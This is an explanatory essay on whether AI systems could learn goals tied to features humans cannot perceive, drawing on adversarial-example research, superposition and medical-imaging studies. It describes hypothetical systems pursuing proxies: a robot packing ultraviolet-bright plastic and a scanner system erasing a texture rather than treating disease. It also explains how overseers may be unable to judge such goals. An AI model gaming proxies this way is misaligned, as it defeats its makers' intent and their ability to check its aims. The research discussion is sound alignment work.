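# AI goals that depend on features of the world humans cannot perceive

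## What it means for a goal to depend on something humans cannot perceive

An AI system that learns from data can pick up regularities that people cannot sense or have no concept for. If the system also pursues goals, one of those regularities might become part of a goal. This is a concern for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems aim at what people want them to aim at. People usually check a system's aims by watching what it does and judging the results, and they can judge only what they can notice and understand. A broader version of the worry is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which finds the worry less pressing than the book does, describes it as the fear that training leaves AIs with a tangle of "strange, inhuman drives" that happened to earn reward.

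Suppose a company builds a plum-picking robot with a camera that registers ultraviolet light as well as the colours people see. During training, an inspector looks over each crate and awards a point for every ripe plum. In this orchard, the waxy bloom on ripe plums reflects ultraviolet strongly, but the skin of unripe ones does not. After some weeks, the robot fills its crates with ripe plums and almost nothing else. Then somebody leaves a roll of grey plastic sheeting under a tree, and the robot tears it up and packs the scraps. The inspector can see nothing that the scraps and the plums have in common, because the feature they share is that both are bright in ultraviolet.

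The robot's response to the plastic has two possible explanations. It may want ripe plums and have mistaken the scraps for fruit. Or it may have wanted ultraviolet brightness all along, and no one had been able to discover this in the orchard.

### Features, representations and learned goals

A *feature* is a property of an input or of the world that a system can detect and respond to. An *imperceptible feature* is one that humans cannot detect with their unaided senses, even if they can measure or describe it. Ultraviolet reflectance is an imperceptible feature that the robot can detect.

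*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) defines a *representation* as a structure inside the system that meets two conditions. Variation in the structure must systematically track a regularity across a range of contexts, and the structure must play a reproducible part in the system's computation or output. For example, the robot's neural network represents ultraviolet brightness if some quantity in the network rises and falls with the ultraviolet brightness of whatever is in view, and if the robot reaches for duller objects when engineers raise that quantity directly. The second condition matters because anyone can draw an arbitrary line through a network's possible internal states and call the states on one side a property, but most such lines correspond to nothing the network uses.

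The *training signal* is the inspector's points. Training adjusts the network's settings to make behaviour that earned points more likely. The points don't describe what the inspector had in mind. As long as the ripe plums are also the bright ones, picking for ripeness and picking for brightness earn the same score, so the score alone cannot make training favour one over the other. Ultraviolet brightness is a *proxy*, meaning a feature that accompanied reward in training but may not accompany it later.

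A *learned goal* is what a trained system steers towards across varied situations, which may differ from what its training rewarded. The situations must vary because both candidate goals predict the same crates inside the orchard. A learned goal is distinct from competence. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that can use the same flying skill to deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Knowing what a system steers towards is also not enough to determine how it works internally. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, can summarise a pattern of choices without identifying the internal representation that generates them.

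### Why a goal depends on the agent's model of the world

*Math for AI safety* lays out the standard formal picture, in which an agent never sees the world directly. At step $t$ the world is in a state $z_t$. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, a noisy and incomplete function of that state, and chooses an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $z_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. To act sensibly, the agent needs a world-model made up of a probability distribution $p$ relating states to observations and a transition rule $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ for how actions change states. Its goal can then be a utility function $u(\tau)$, which gives a number to each trajectory $\tau$, a whole course of events as the model describes it. The agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to model the world.

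A utility function can reward a difference only if the agent's model of the world represents it. Suppose a robot's model records the position, size and ultraviolet brightness of objects but has no variable for ripeness. A crate of ripe plums and a crate of scraps that match on all three are then the same state in the model, so every utility function on those states gives them the same number. Only a richer model can fix this. Conversely, if the model contains a variable that its makers lack, a utility function can express goals that its makers could not have written down.

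Even very simple goals have this dependence. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that an agent's model must include paperclips before the agent can want as many of them as possible. It adds that nobody has a clear account of what it takes for a model to represent paperclips at all. The thing in the model also doesn't have to exist. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This goal makes sense in a model that includes ghosts, but it is hard to say what would satisfy it in a world without them.

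A programmer who assigns utilities by hand must first understand the agent's ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, remarks that programmers will usually understand an ontology they designed but may well not understand one the agent learned from experience. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces its physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The goal is then defined in terms that have no clear meaning in the agent's new model, a situation de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. People seem to get through such changes fairly well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains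 that people care about things like tables and chairs, and so can keep their values while their low-level knowledge shifts radically. This offers some reassurance, but mainly for goals about things the new model still contains.

### Three grades of remoteness

Ultraviolet light is a mild case, because people cannot see it but have a name for it, instruments that detect it and a theory that explains it. Many features that govern the lives of animals are like this. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) asked readers to picture a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, filled with the perceptions that it alone has. He held that an animal's perceptions and actions together form a closed unit, its *Umwelt*. His best-known example is the tick, which has no eyes. The mated female uses her skin's general sensitivity to light to find her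 way to the tip of a twig, where she waits. She drops when she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of all mammals. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and bores in. Otherwise, she climbs back up. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that once she is through the surface, she will drink any fluid of the right temperature.

In the membrane experiments, butyric acid, warmth and a surface to pierce are enough to trigger a tick's feeding behaviour, though a walker who watched ticks would conclude that they seek the blood of mammals. Humans can readily understand these triggers, because a chemist can bottle the acid and a thermometer can measure the warmth. Von Uexküll would have objected to applying the lesson to machines, since he held that an animal is a subject, comparable to the engineer who operates a machine rather than to the machine itself.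 All that carries over is that an agent's behaviour may depend on a few features of its surroundings that an observer would not think to check.

Humans may instead be unable to perceive a feature because its description is too long. Suppose a robot's choices depend on forty thousand comparisons between pixels, each with its own weight. Each comparison is easy to understand (this pixel is brighter than that one), but nobody could hold the weighted sum in mind or check it by eye. Pierucci and colleagues give a general count of properties: if a site in a network can take $N$ states, there are $2^N$ ways to sort those states into two groups, and each way defines a property. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties, a number with 309 digits. With a hundred such units, $N$ is about $10^{30}$, and most of the properties have no description much shorter than a list with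 an entry for every state.

Those figures exaggerate the practical difficulty. Pierucci and colleagues stress that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that play no role in the computation. The network's own settings completely describe any property it does compute. A large model has billions of these settings, which is far fewer than $10^{30}$ but still far more than a person can read and understand.

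Humans might be unable to understand some features of the world even with more paper and more patience, because no human concept would be adequate to them. The classic discussion is Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by sonar, and Nagel argues that humans can form at most a schematic conception of what that is like for the bat. He concludes more generally that some facts are "beyond the reach of human concepts", and he distinguishes two ways this could happen. Humans may not have developed the concepts yet. Transfinite numbers, for example, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them. Or the structure of the human mind may prevent it from using the concepts, however long the species lasts.

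Nagel's point concerns experience, while the subject here is representation and aims. The two differ even in the bat, whose foreign sense detects distance, size, shape, motion and texture, all of which people can see. On Nagel's account, human science can also understand the bat's physiology, much as a Martian without vision could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon without ever grasping how it figures in human experience. Conversely, a machine might experience nothing and still sort the world in a way that nobody can translate. Nagel allows that functional and intentional states could be attributed to robots with no experience.

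An *alien concept* is one that a system uses in its computation and that cannot effectively be translated into human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues give a hypothetical example, an internal feature that responds when a speaker makes a false promise, when a musical cadence avoids the chord it led the listener to expect, when an exception changes how a legal rule should be read, when a branch near the end of a program changes its output, and when the object that first catches the eye in a picture turns out to be part of the background. "An expectation that gets revised" roughly describes these cases, but the network's own grouping might be more exact, leaving out some revised expectations and including other things for reasons that no human concept captures. Whether trained networks contain alien concepts is an empirical question, and arguments about the limits of human concepts support different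 answers. The boundary is also vague because it depends on what counts as an adequate translation. A description good enough for an engineer who wants to predict a robot's behavior may not satisfy someone who wants to know what the robot is representing.

### Using a feature as evidence and caring about it

An agent with an ordinary goal can rely on a feature that humans cannot perceive. Suppose a program detects a disease in medical scans from a faint texture that no radiologist can see, and biopsies confirm its findings. The program uses the texture as evidence of disease, and finding disease is a familiar goal in medicine.

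Suppose the same pattern is present in a system that orders treatments and controls the scanner, and the system discovers a scanner setting that removes the texture from the image without affecting the disease. If its goal is to reduce disease, the setting is useless, and the system will stop relying on the texture in images made with that setting. If its goal is to eliminate the texture, it will use the setting for every patient. Systems with these two goals could have had identical records until they discovered the setting.

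People mostly care about the world itself rather than their observations of it. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are a function of latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as other people's happiness. Someone can want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, and never learn whether they are. But an agent can also be built with a goal that concerns its own inputs. De Blanc mentions AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. This design avoids the ontological crisis, since the agent's possible inputs stay the same however much its model of physics changes. De Blanc still rejects it because builders want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

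For very simple systems, there may be no fact about which feature of the world a goal is about. Some bacteria contain chains of magnetic minerals that orient them like compass needles. In the Northern Hemisphere, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), they generally respond to high oxygen by swimming towards geomagnetic north, which takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts the philosopher Fred Dretske's point that this looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, but that the magnets worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. The history of selection fits both descriptions, because the bacteria found the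 water by following the magnetic field.

Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new routes to the same distant feature. If an agent keeps learning new cues that all lead it to water without oxygen, it is hard to maintain that it was tracking any one cue. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so each creature's list of cues is finite, and one could still say that it tracked the list. The proposal may therefore fail as a definition of content, but it is quite a good practical test for aims as well as representations. A pressure sensor in the plum robot's gripper, for example, would let it learn that the scraps are flat and dry. If it then drops them and begins to squeeze things before packing them, its goal was probably ripe plums. If it has plainly learned the difference and still packs plastic, its goal is ultraviolet brightness.

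### Strange goals and goals that nobody can state

Even in that second outcome, the robot's goal would fit in a short sentence: pack whatever reflects ultraviolet. A goal can be strange and still be easy to state. The standard example of a strange goal is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. LessWrong's *Squiggle maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that many people took the story to be about an AI whose makers had told it to manufacture paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the humans gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The newer name fits his reading, since the AI now collects molecular squiggles. Although these are too small to see, anyone can understand the goal from a one-line description.

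A fair test of whether people can state a goal is whether someone who has only the statement can sort new cases as the agent would. With paperclips this is easy, apart from a few borderline cases. Suppose instead that an agent seeks situations that activate the hypothetical feature linking false promises, cadences and legal exceptions. Someone told that "it likes revised expectations" would predict the agent correctly much of the time, but would not see why the other predictions failed. Researchers might still be able to locate the feature in the network and measure its effects. Pierucci and colleagues call this *designation* and distinguish it from *interpretation*, which is saying what the feature stands for. The researchers could then truthfully say "it seeks whatever activates feature 4,071", but they would have to run the network to learn whether a new situation qualified.

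A goal that depends on something humans cannot perceive may not look odd to them. An agent with such a goal might draft sound contracts and tell good stories for years, and the people around it would describe its goal with the nearest familiar word.

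## Predictive patterns that machines use and people miss

Real neural networks rely on patterns that people miss. The best-studied examples come from image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures how to sort new ones into classes such as cats and ships. A classifier that is usually right can badly misclassify a picture after a change that nobody would notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an *adversarial example*. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a network that classified a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after researchers had adjusted the pixels very slightly.

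*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks make these errors because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't see. On this account, the adjustment swaps the faint pattern associated with pandas for the one associated with gibbons, and leaves the visible animal unchanged. Many researchers had at first blamed flaws in the networks, which might have memorised accidental details of their training pictures. Much current discussion of machines that use features humans cannot perceive starts from this paper.

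### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes. Each picture $x$ has a label $y$, which is $+1$ for one class (say cats) and $-1$ for the other (dogs). A feature $f$ is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. The feature is *useful* if, for some positive $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

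In words, the number tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. The feature is *robust* if it stays useful even when an adversary makes the most damaging change $\delta$ that the rules permit to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma , \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, which researchers usually limit to ones too small to notice. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary pictures, but the permitted changes can reverse its correlation with the label. These definitions depend on human perception only through the choice of $\Delta$.

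A feature can be both very predictive and very fragile. Suppose one measurement of a picture averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both follow bell curves, the first identifies the animal correctly about 84% of the time and the second about 98% of the time. But lowering the second measurement by just 0.02 gives a typical cat the value of a typical dog. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical model of this kind and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Some tiny differences in the data are very informative, but the limit on how far an adversary can alter an input treats all differences of the same size alike.

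Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that people miss if both predict the label equally well. Engineers can discourage reliance on such features with *adversarial training*, in which the network is trained on versions of each picture altered, within a set limit, to cause the most error.

### Learning the right answers from labels that look wrong

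To test whether non-robust features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which these features were almost the only thing that matched the labels. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a target class, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class, and saved the result with the target class as its label. To a person, the pictures would look mislabelled, with a cat labelled "ship" or a truck labelled "frog". The team then trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

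They chose the target classes in two ways. One version picked the target at random, so a picture's visible content gave almost no clue to its label. The other used a fixed swap, giving every picture of one class the same wrong label. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the untouched test photographs.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
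|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adjusted pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adjusted pictures, fixed swap | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a fixed swap that moved each class one place along the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". A network that learned shapes from this set would call an ordinary deer a dog, while one that learned the faint patterns would get it right, since every training picture labelled "deer" carried the deer pattern. Accuracy was 33.4% with the swap and 62.0% with random targets, compared with about 10% for guessing. The swap is the more convincing test despite its lower score. With random targets, the adjustment might also push a picture's visible features slightly towards the target,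 and the new network could learn from those features. With the swap, learning from visible features would lower the score.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. To rebuild each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave a network that resisted small adjustments much better than one trained on the originals. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network trained on rebuilt pictures kept 42.2% accuracy under attack when each colour value could move by up to 3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, while a normally trained one kept 3.7%. With up to 8 steps, the advantage almost vanished, and the network trained on rebuilt pictures kept 2.0%,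 compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

Several groups replicated and expanded on the results soon after they appeared, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The relabelling experiment has since worked on medical images, which shows that the effect is not limited to photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five datasets that included X-rays, ultrasound and microscope slides. A network trained only on mislabelled chest X-rays recognised pneumonia with 81.62% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. On tissue slides, accuracy was 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so these figures don't indicate how a hospital system would perform.

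Mouton and colleagues also measured the benefits and risks of relying on these patterns. Adversarial training, which discourages networks from using them, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the team degraded the test pictures with blur, noise and similar changes, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.78% accuracy against the ordinary network's 24.89%. The same reversal appeared in four of the five sets.

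### How far people can describe the patterns

Researchers have learned a fair amount about these patterns, even though people don't see them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.00% of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on another 4.28%. Filtering out the finest detail cut the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%. On the second group, a milder filter raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8%. Fine detail therefore seems to help the network with some photographs and mislead it on others.

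The second result is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy that starts at zero can only rise, and any disturbance may change how a borderline picture is classified. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from pictures that had misled the network and added it to other pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The added detail carried the wrong answer over in only 0.17% of cases. The network is misled by a relation between the fine detail and the layout of one particular picture, so nobody could isolate the misleading feature and recognise it elsewhere.

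Some of the patterns may be small pieces of things that people recognise, such as part of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) by showing pictures rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network to a network that had learned only from mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. If the faint patterns were unrelated to the visible ones, the second network should have scored 10%, the chance level. It scored 21% to 23%, or 11% to 14% with the fixed swap, which penalises any reliance on visible features. This suggests a modest overlap, and even these scores may overstate it, because Crawford and colleagues later found that pictures rebuilt in this way still contain non-robust features.

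These patterns are more remote from humans than ultraviolet light is. Researchers can say roughly where the information lies, but a full description, such as a list of the robot's forty thousand pixel comparisons, would be too long for anyone to use. None of the experiments shows that describing the patterns would require a concept humans lack.

### Whether the patterns belong to the pictures

An alteration can also fool a network without using any pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that exploit flaws in one classifier. Other networks learn nothing from these examples. To estimate how common they are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and tested them on a picture that fooled the original. If the alteration uses a pattern in the data, separately trained copies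 should mostly have learned that pattern, and the alteration should affect them too. If it hardly affects them, the weakness probably lies in the original network's weights.

The answer depended heavily on the size of the alteration. In the table, an alteration counts as a flaw of one network if it moved the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes.

| Largest change to each colour value, in steps out of 255 | Share of successful alterations that hardly affected the copies |
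|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Crawford and colleagues then built relabelled training sets from alterations chosen not to affect the copies. Networks trained on those sets scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed swap, about the same as guessing. The smallest successful alterations are therefore often just flaws in one network, and they are not good evidence of a hidden property of the world. The networks in the original experiment must have learned from something else, because they could not have learned to recognise ordinary photographs from one network's flaws.

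In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that the patterns help a network trained on labels but deny that this makes them real features. They point out that a meaningless mark also helps with classification if someone adds it to every picture of a class. They argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that use no labels: filling in hidden parts of a picture, recognising two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, and removing noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned, and divided that by the accuracy the same method reached with complete pictures.

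A feature's overall score was its worst result across these three methods and ordinary training with labels. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

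This conclusion depends on what "real" means. The results do show that the patterns are much less generally useful than shapes and colours, and so less likely to be discovered by every capable system. But a network that learned only from them could still sort untouched photographs, so the patterns must be present in those photographs. A faint signal that separates cats from dogs may do little to help a method that fills in missing patches. Someone worried about a particular AI system would also get little reassurance from knowing that a system with different training would have ignored the pattern.

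### Too many features in too few dimensions

Adversarial examples may also arise from the way networks store information. Each layer holds information as a list of numbers, and a feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than $n$ features if their directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this *superposition*.

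Its cost is interference. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length one, so that the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum at the end is the unwanted contribution of all the other features. If 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each adds only 0.005, but together they add 0.5, which may be enough to switch feature $j$ on. The pixel changes would look like noise, because the 100 features need not be related to one another or to the attacker's target class.

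Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. When features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them, and small alterations did more damage. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis could not change the packing directly in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, so they trained a second network to rewrite ResNet18's activity as a short list of active features. The second network was more accurate on versions of ResNet18 that had gone through adversarial training. This suggests less packing in those versions, though Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the measure is indirect and that other causes may be at work.

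They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. In their view, the altered pictures contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", and a new network can learn something true from those combinations. If so, what looks like one invisible pattern might be a mixture of many features, some of them familiar. That would weaken the case that the network had found a hidden property of the world.

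Work in 2026 has partly reconciled this account with the original one. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) showed in small artificial networks that features which tend to occur together in the data constrain how a network arranges its directions. When the data imposed no such structure, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and an attack made for one worked on another 5% of the time. With strongly structured data, the arrangements nearly matched and attacks transferred 98% of the time. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks learned from similar data, even when interference is what makes the networks vulnerable.

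Stevinson and colleagues also found that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause. In the artificial task, they could not produce any adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts once the network had as many dimensions as classes. But when they forced ten classes through two dimensions in image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions largely predicted how an attack affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, so something else had to explain most of the pattern.

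*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) directly connects the packing to non-robust features. Elimadi gave miniature networks 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint enough for a small alteration to swamp them. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 faint features at each of the four rates of occurrence tested. At two of those rates, networks with ordinary training kept all 100. Adversarial training may therefore reduce packing by making faint features not worth keeping. This result is fairly easy to get in the miniature task, where a network loses little by failing to reproduce a faint feature, but in a real classifier a faint feature may decide the label. The experiment still shows how both accounts could be true. Ordinary training could collect many faint but predictive patterns, and the resulting packing could give an attacker additional ways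 to fool the network.

### Features and artefacts

Data can contain a pattern that does not belong to the thing the data describe. Buckner argues that participants in the debate had considered only signal and noise and had overlooked *artefacts*, which are predictive patterns produced by the way a recording or processing method interacts with its subject. A lens flare in a photograph carries accurate information about where the sun was, but the bright disc was not in the scene. Buckner also gives an example from personal experience, in which sunlight flickering through the trees of a German forest reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. During that stay, the aura was a perfect sign of cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not part of the forest.

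A network's faint patterns might be like the lens flare or like the plumage of some birds. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts help explain the birds' courtship, so dismissing them because humans cannot see them would be a mistake. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on the purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so they are part of the picture in that film.

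Buckner suggests several ways to tell the cases apart. One is to put the same data through very different methods and see whether the same feature turns up. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods is a test of this kind, and its result is some evidence for artefacts. The result isn't conclusive because, as Buckner warns, researchers need to know which choices produce an artefact before they know which to vary. Another test is to intervene on the feature. If changing it changes the thing of interest in a predictable way, the feature is probably not a mere artefact, whereas removing a migraine aura with medicine would leave the trees unchanged.

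### Recorded race in X-rays

In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. Radiologists know of no obvious sign of race in such images, and people could not see how the networks made their predictions. The team scored each network by how often it would rank a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and they held up on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

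The team then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61, so none of these could account for the result. The team could not identify any single part of the body that the networks depended on. The networks could still predict race when the team filtered out either the coarse structure of an image or its fine detail, even when experts could no longer recognise the filtered images as X-rays. The information seems to be spread widely through the image, unlike the fine detail in Zhang and colleagues' photographs.

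Later work traced part of the explanation to how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, showed in two large collections that technical settings affect the networks' predictions of race, partly because the collections contain different kinds of images for different groups of patients. Adjusting for these differences also reduced a known bias of diagnostic networks, which missed disease more often in underserved groups. In Buckner's terms, this part of the signal is an artefact, because it predicts the patient's recorded race from how the image was made rather than from the patient's body. Lotter does not suggest that the settings explain all of the networks' ability to predict race.

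A technician can read the technical settings off a machine, so they are as easy to describe as ultraviolet light. Nobody has yet described the rest, which may turn out to be a long list of small differences. The networks predict a familiar social category, and the difficulty of finding its traces doesn't show that human concepts can't describe them.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

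*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a much older example in hardware. Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose connections software can change. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second. It could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock to measure time. A computer started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one into the physical chip, measured the output, and bred the next generation mainly from the best performers. After a few thousand generations, the circuit did the job almost perfectly.

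No engineer would have designed the resulting circuit. Thompson held individual cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered, and discovered that some affected the result even though no path of connections led from them to the output. They must have been influencing the rest of the circuit through some physical side effect that digital designers normally try to suppress. The same configuration worked less well on another part of the chip, or when the temperature moved outside the range in which it had evolved. Thompson had removed the usual design rules to see what evolution would do without them, but he had not planned for these particular effects.

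Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, worked out much of how the circuit produced its output. They could not identify the small physical effect that its timing depended on, although they ruled out several candidates, including heat generated by the circuit itself. The effect is hidden from people in roughly the way ultraviolet light is, since it belongs to the ordinary physics of silicon and a sufficiently sensitive instrument could presumably measure it. People can easily tell the tones apart by ear, so only the way the circuit did it was hidden.

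### Why predictive patterns are not yet goals

In all three settings, a learning or search process rewarded a result whether or not people could understand how it was reached. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence that this can lead a network to depend on something people miss, because the network could classify ordinary pictures only if it had learned something true from its mislabelled ones. The evidence that networks have found properties for which humans have no concept is much weaker. Every pattern that researchers have identified so far has been fine detail, a fragment of something familiar, a machine setting or a physical side effect.

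Evidence that a network can detect a feature may not show that the network uses it. *Algorithmic Encoding of Protected Characteristics in Chest X-ray Disease Detection Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined disease-detection networks. A common test trains a small add-on to predict race from such a network's internal activity. The paper found that success on this test is not enough to establish that the network uses race when it diagnoses disease. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because its networks had almost nothing else to use.

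A system can use a pattern to make predictions without having that pattern as a goal. An image classifier receives a picture and returns a label, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, so it never gets to choose between getting the pattern and getting what the pattern stood for. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the tissue slides, their ordinary network made more mistakes. A system that could act and had the faint pattern as a goal in itself might have refocused the microscope or looked for sharper slides.

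The program that adjusted each picture until the classifier gave the chosen answer did steer towards the patterns. But the researchers wrote that program and chose which score it would raise, and the classifier only supplied the score. For a predictor to have a goal, it would have to start choosing its own actions based on a score of that kind.

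## Whether learned concepts must resemble human ones

Experiments on real networks have found patterns that people miss, but have not shown that any are beyond human understanding. This would be reassuring if something about learning, or about the world, pushed machines towards human concepts, but much less so if machines can form almost any concept and researchers have so far identified only the ones that were easiest to describe.

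Some writers ask whether a machine could have a concept that humans can't understand. Others ask what kinds of concepts a learning system tends to form. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because concepts that humans can't understand could be possible but very rare.

### An argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues offer a proof that a network's internal states have more properties than anyone could describe. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. In principle, someone could list all such strings, starting with the one-symbol strings in alphabetical order, then the two-symbol strings, and so on. Every description has a numbered place in this list, so the set of descriptions is *countable*.

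A property of the network's internal state is a set of states, namely all the states that have the property. In the usual mathematical idealisation, each unit's activity can be any real number, so there are infinitely many states. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every subset of an infinite set, and his method is short enough to give here. Choose an endless sequence of different states $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ and let $D_1, D_2, D_3, \dots$ be the properties that the descriptions pick out, in order. Then define a new property $P$ by the rule

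$$z_n \in P \iff z_n \notin D_n .$$

$P$ differs from $D_1$ on the state $z_1$, from $D_2$ on $z_2$, and so on down the list, so none of the descriptions picks it out. Someone could coin a word for $P$, but the same step would then produce another property that the enlarged language cannot describe.

The proof is sound, but it establishes very little about trained networks. A mercury thermometer whose column can stand at any height also has more properties than there are descriptions, but that does not mean it contains alien concepts. A trained network's stored settings are a finite description of every property it computes, so no such network uses the properties that the proof shows to be indescribable. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a model uses any property beyond human concepts.

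Real networks also store their activity with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and a long enough list of those states could describe any property. The argument therefore leaves only the practical problem that such a list may be too long to use.

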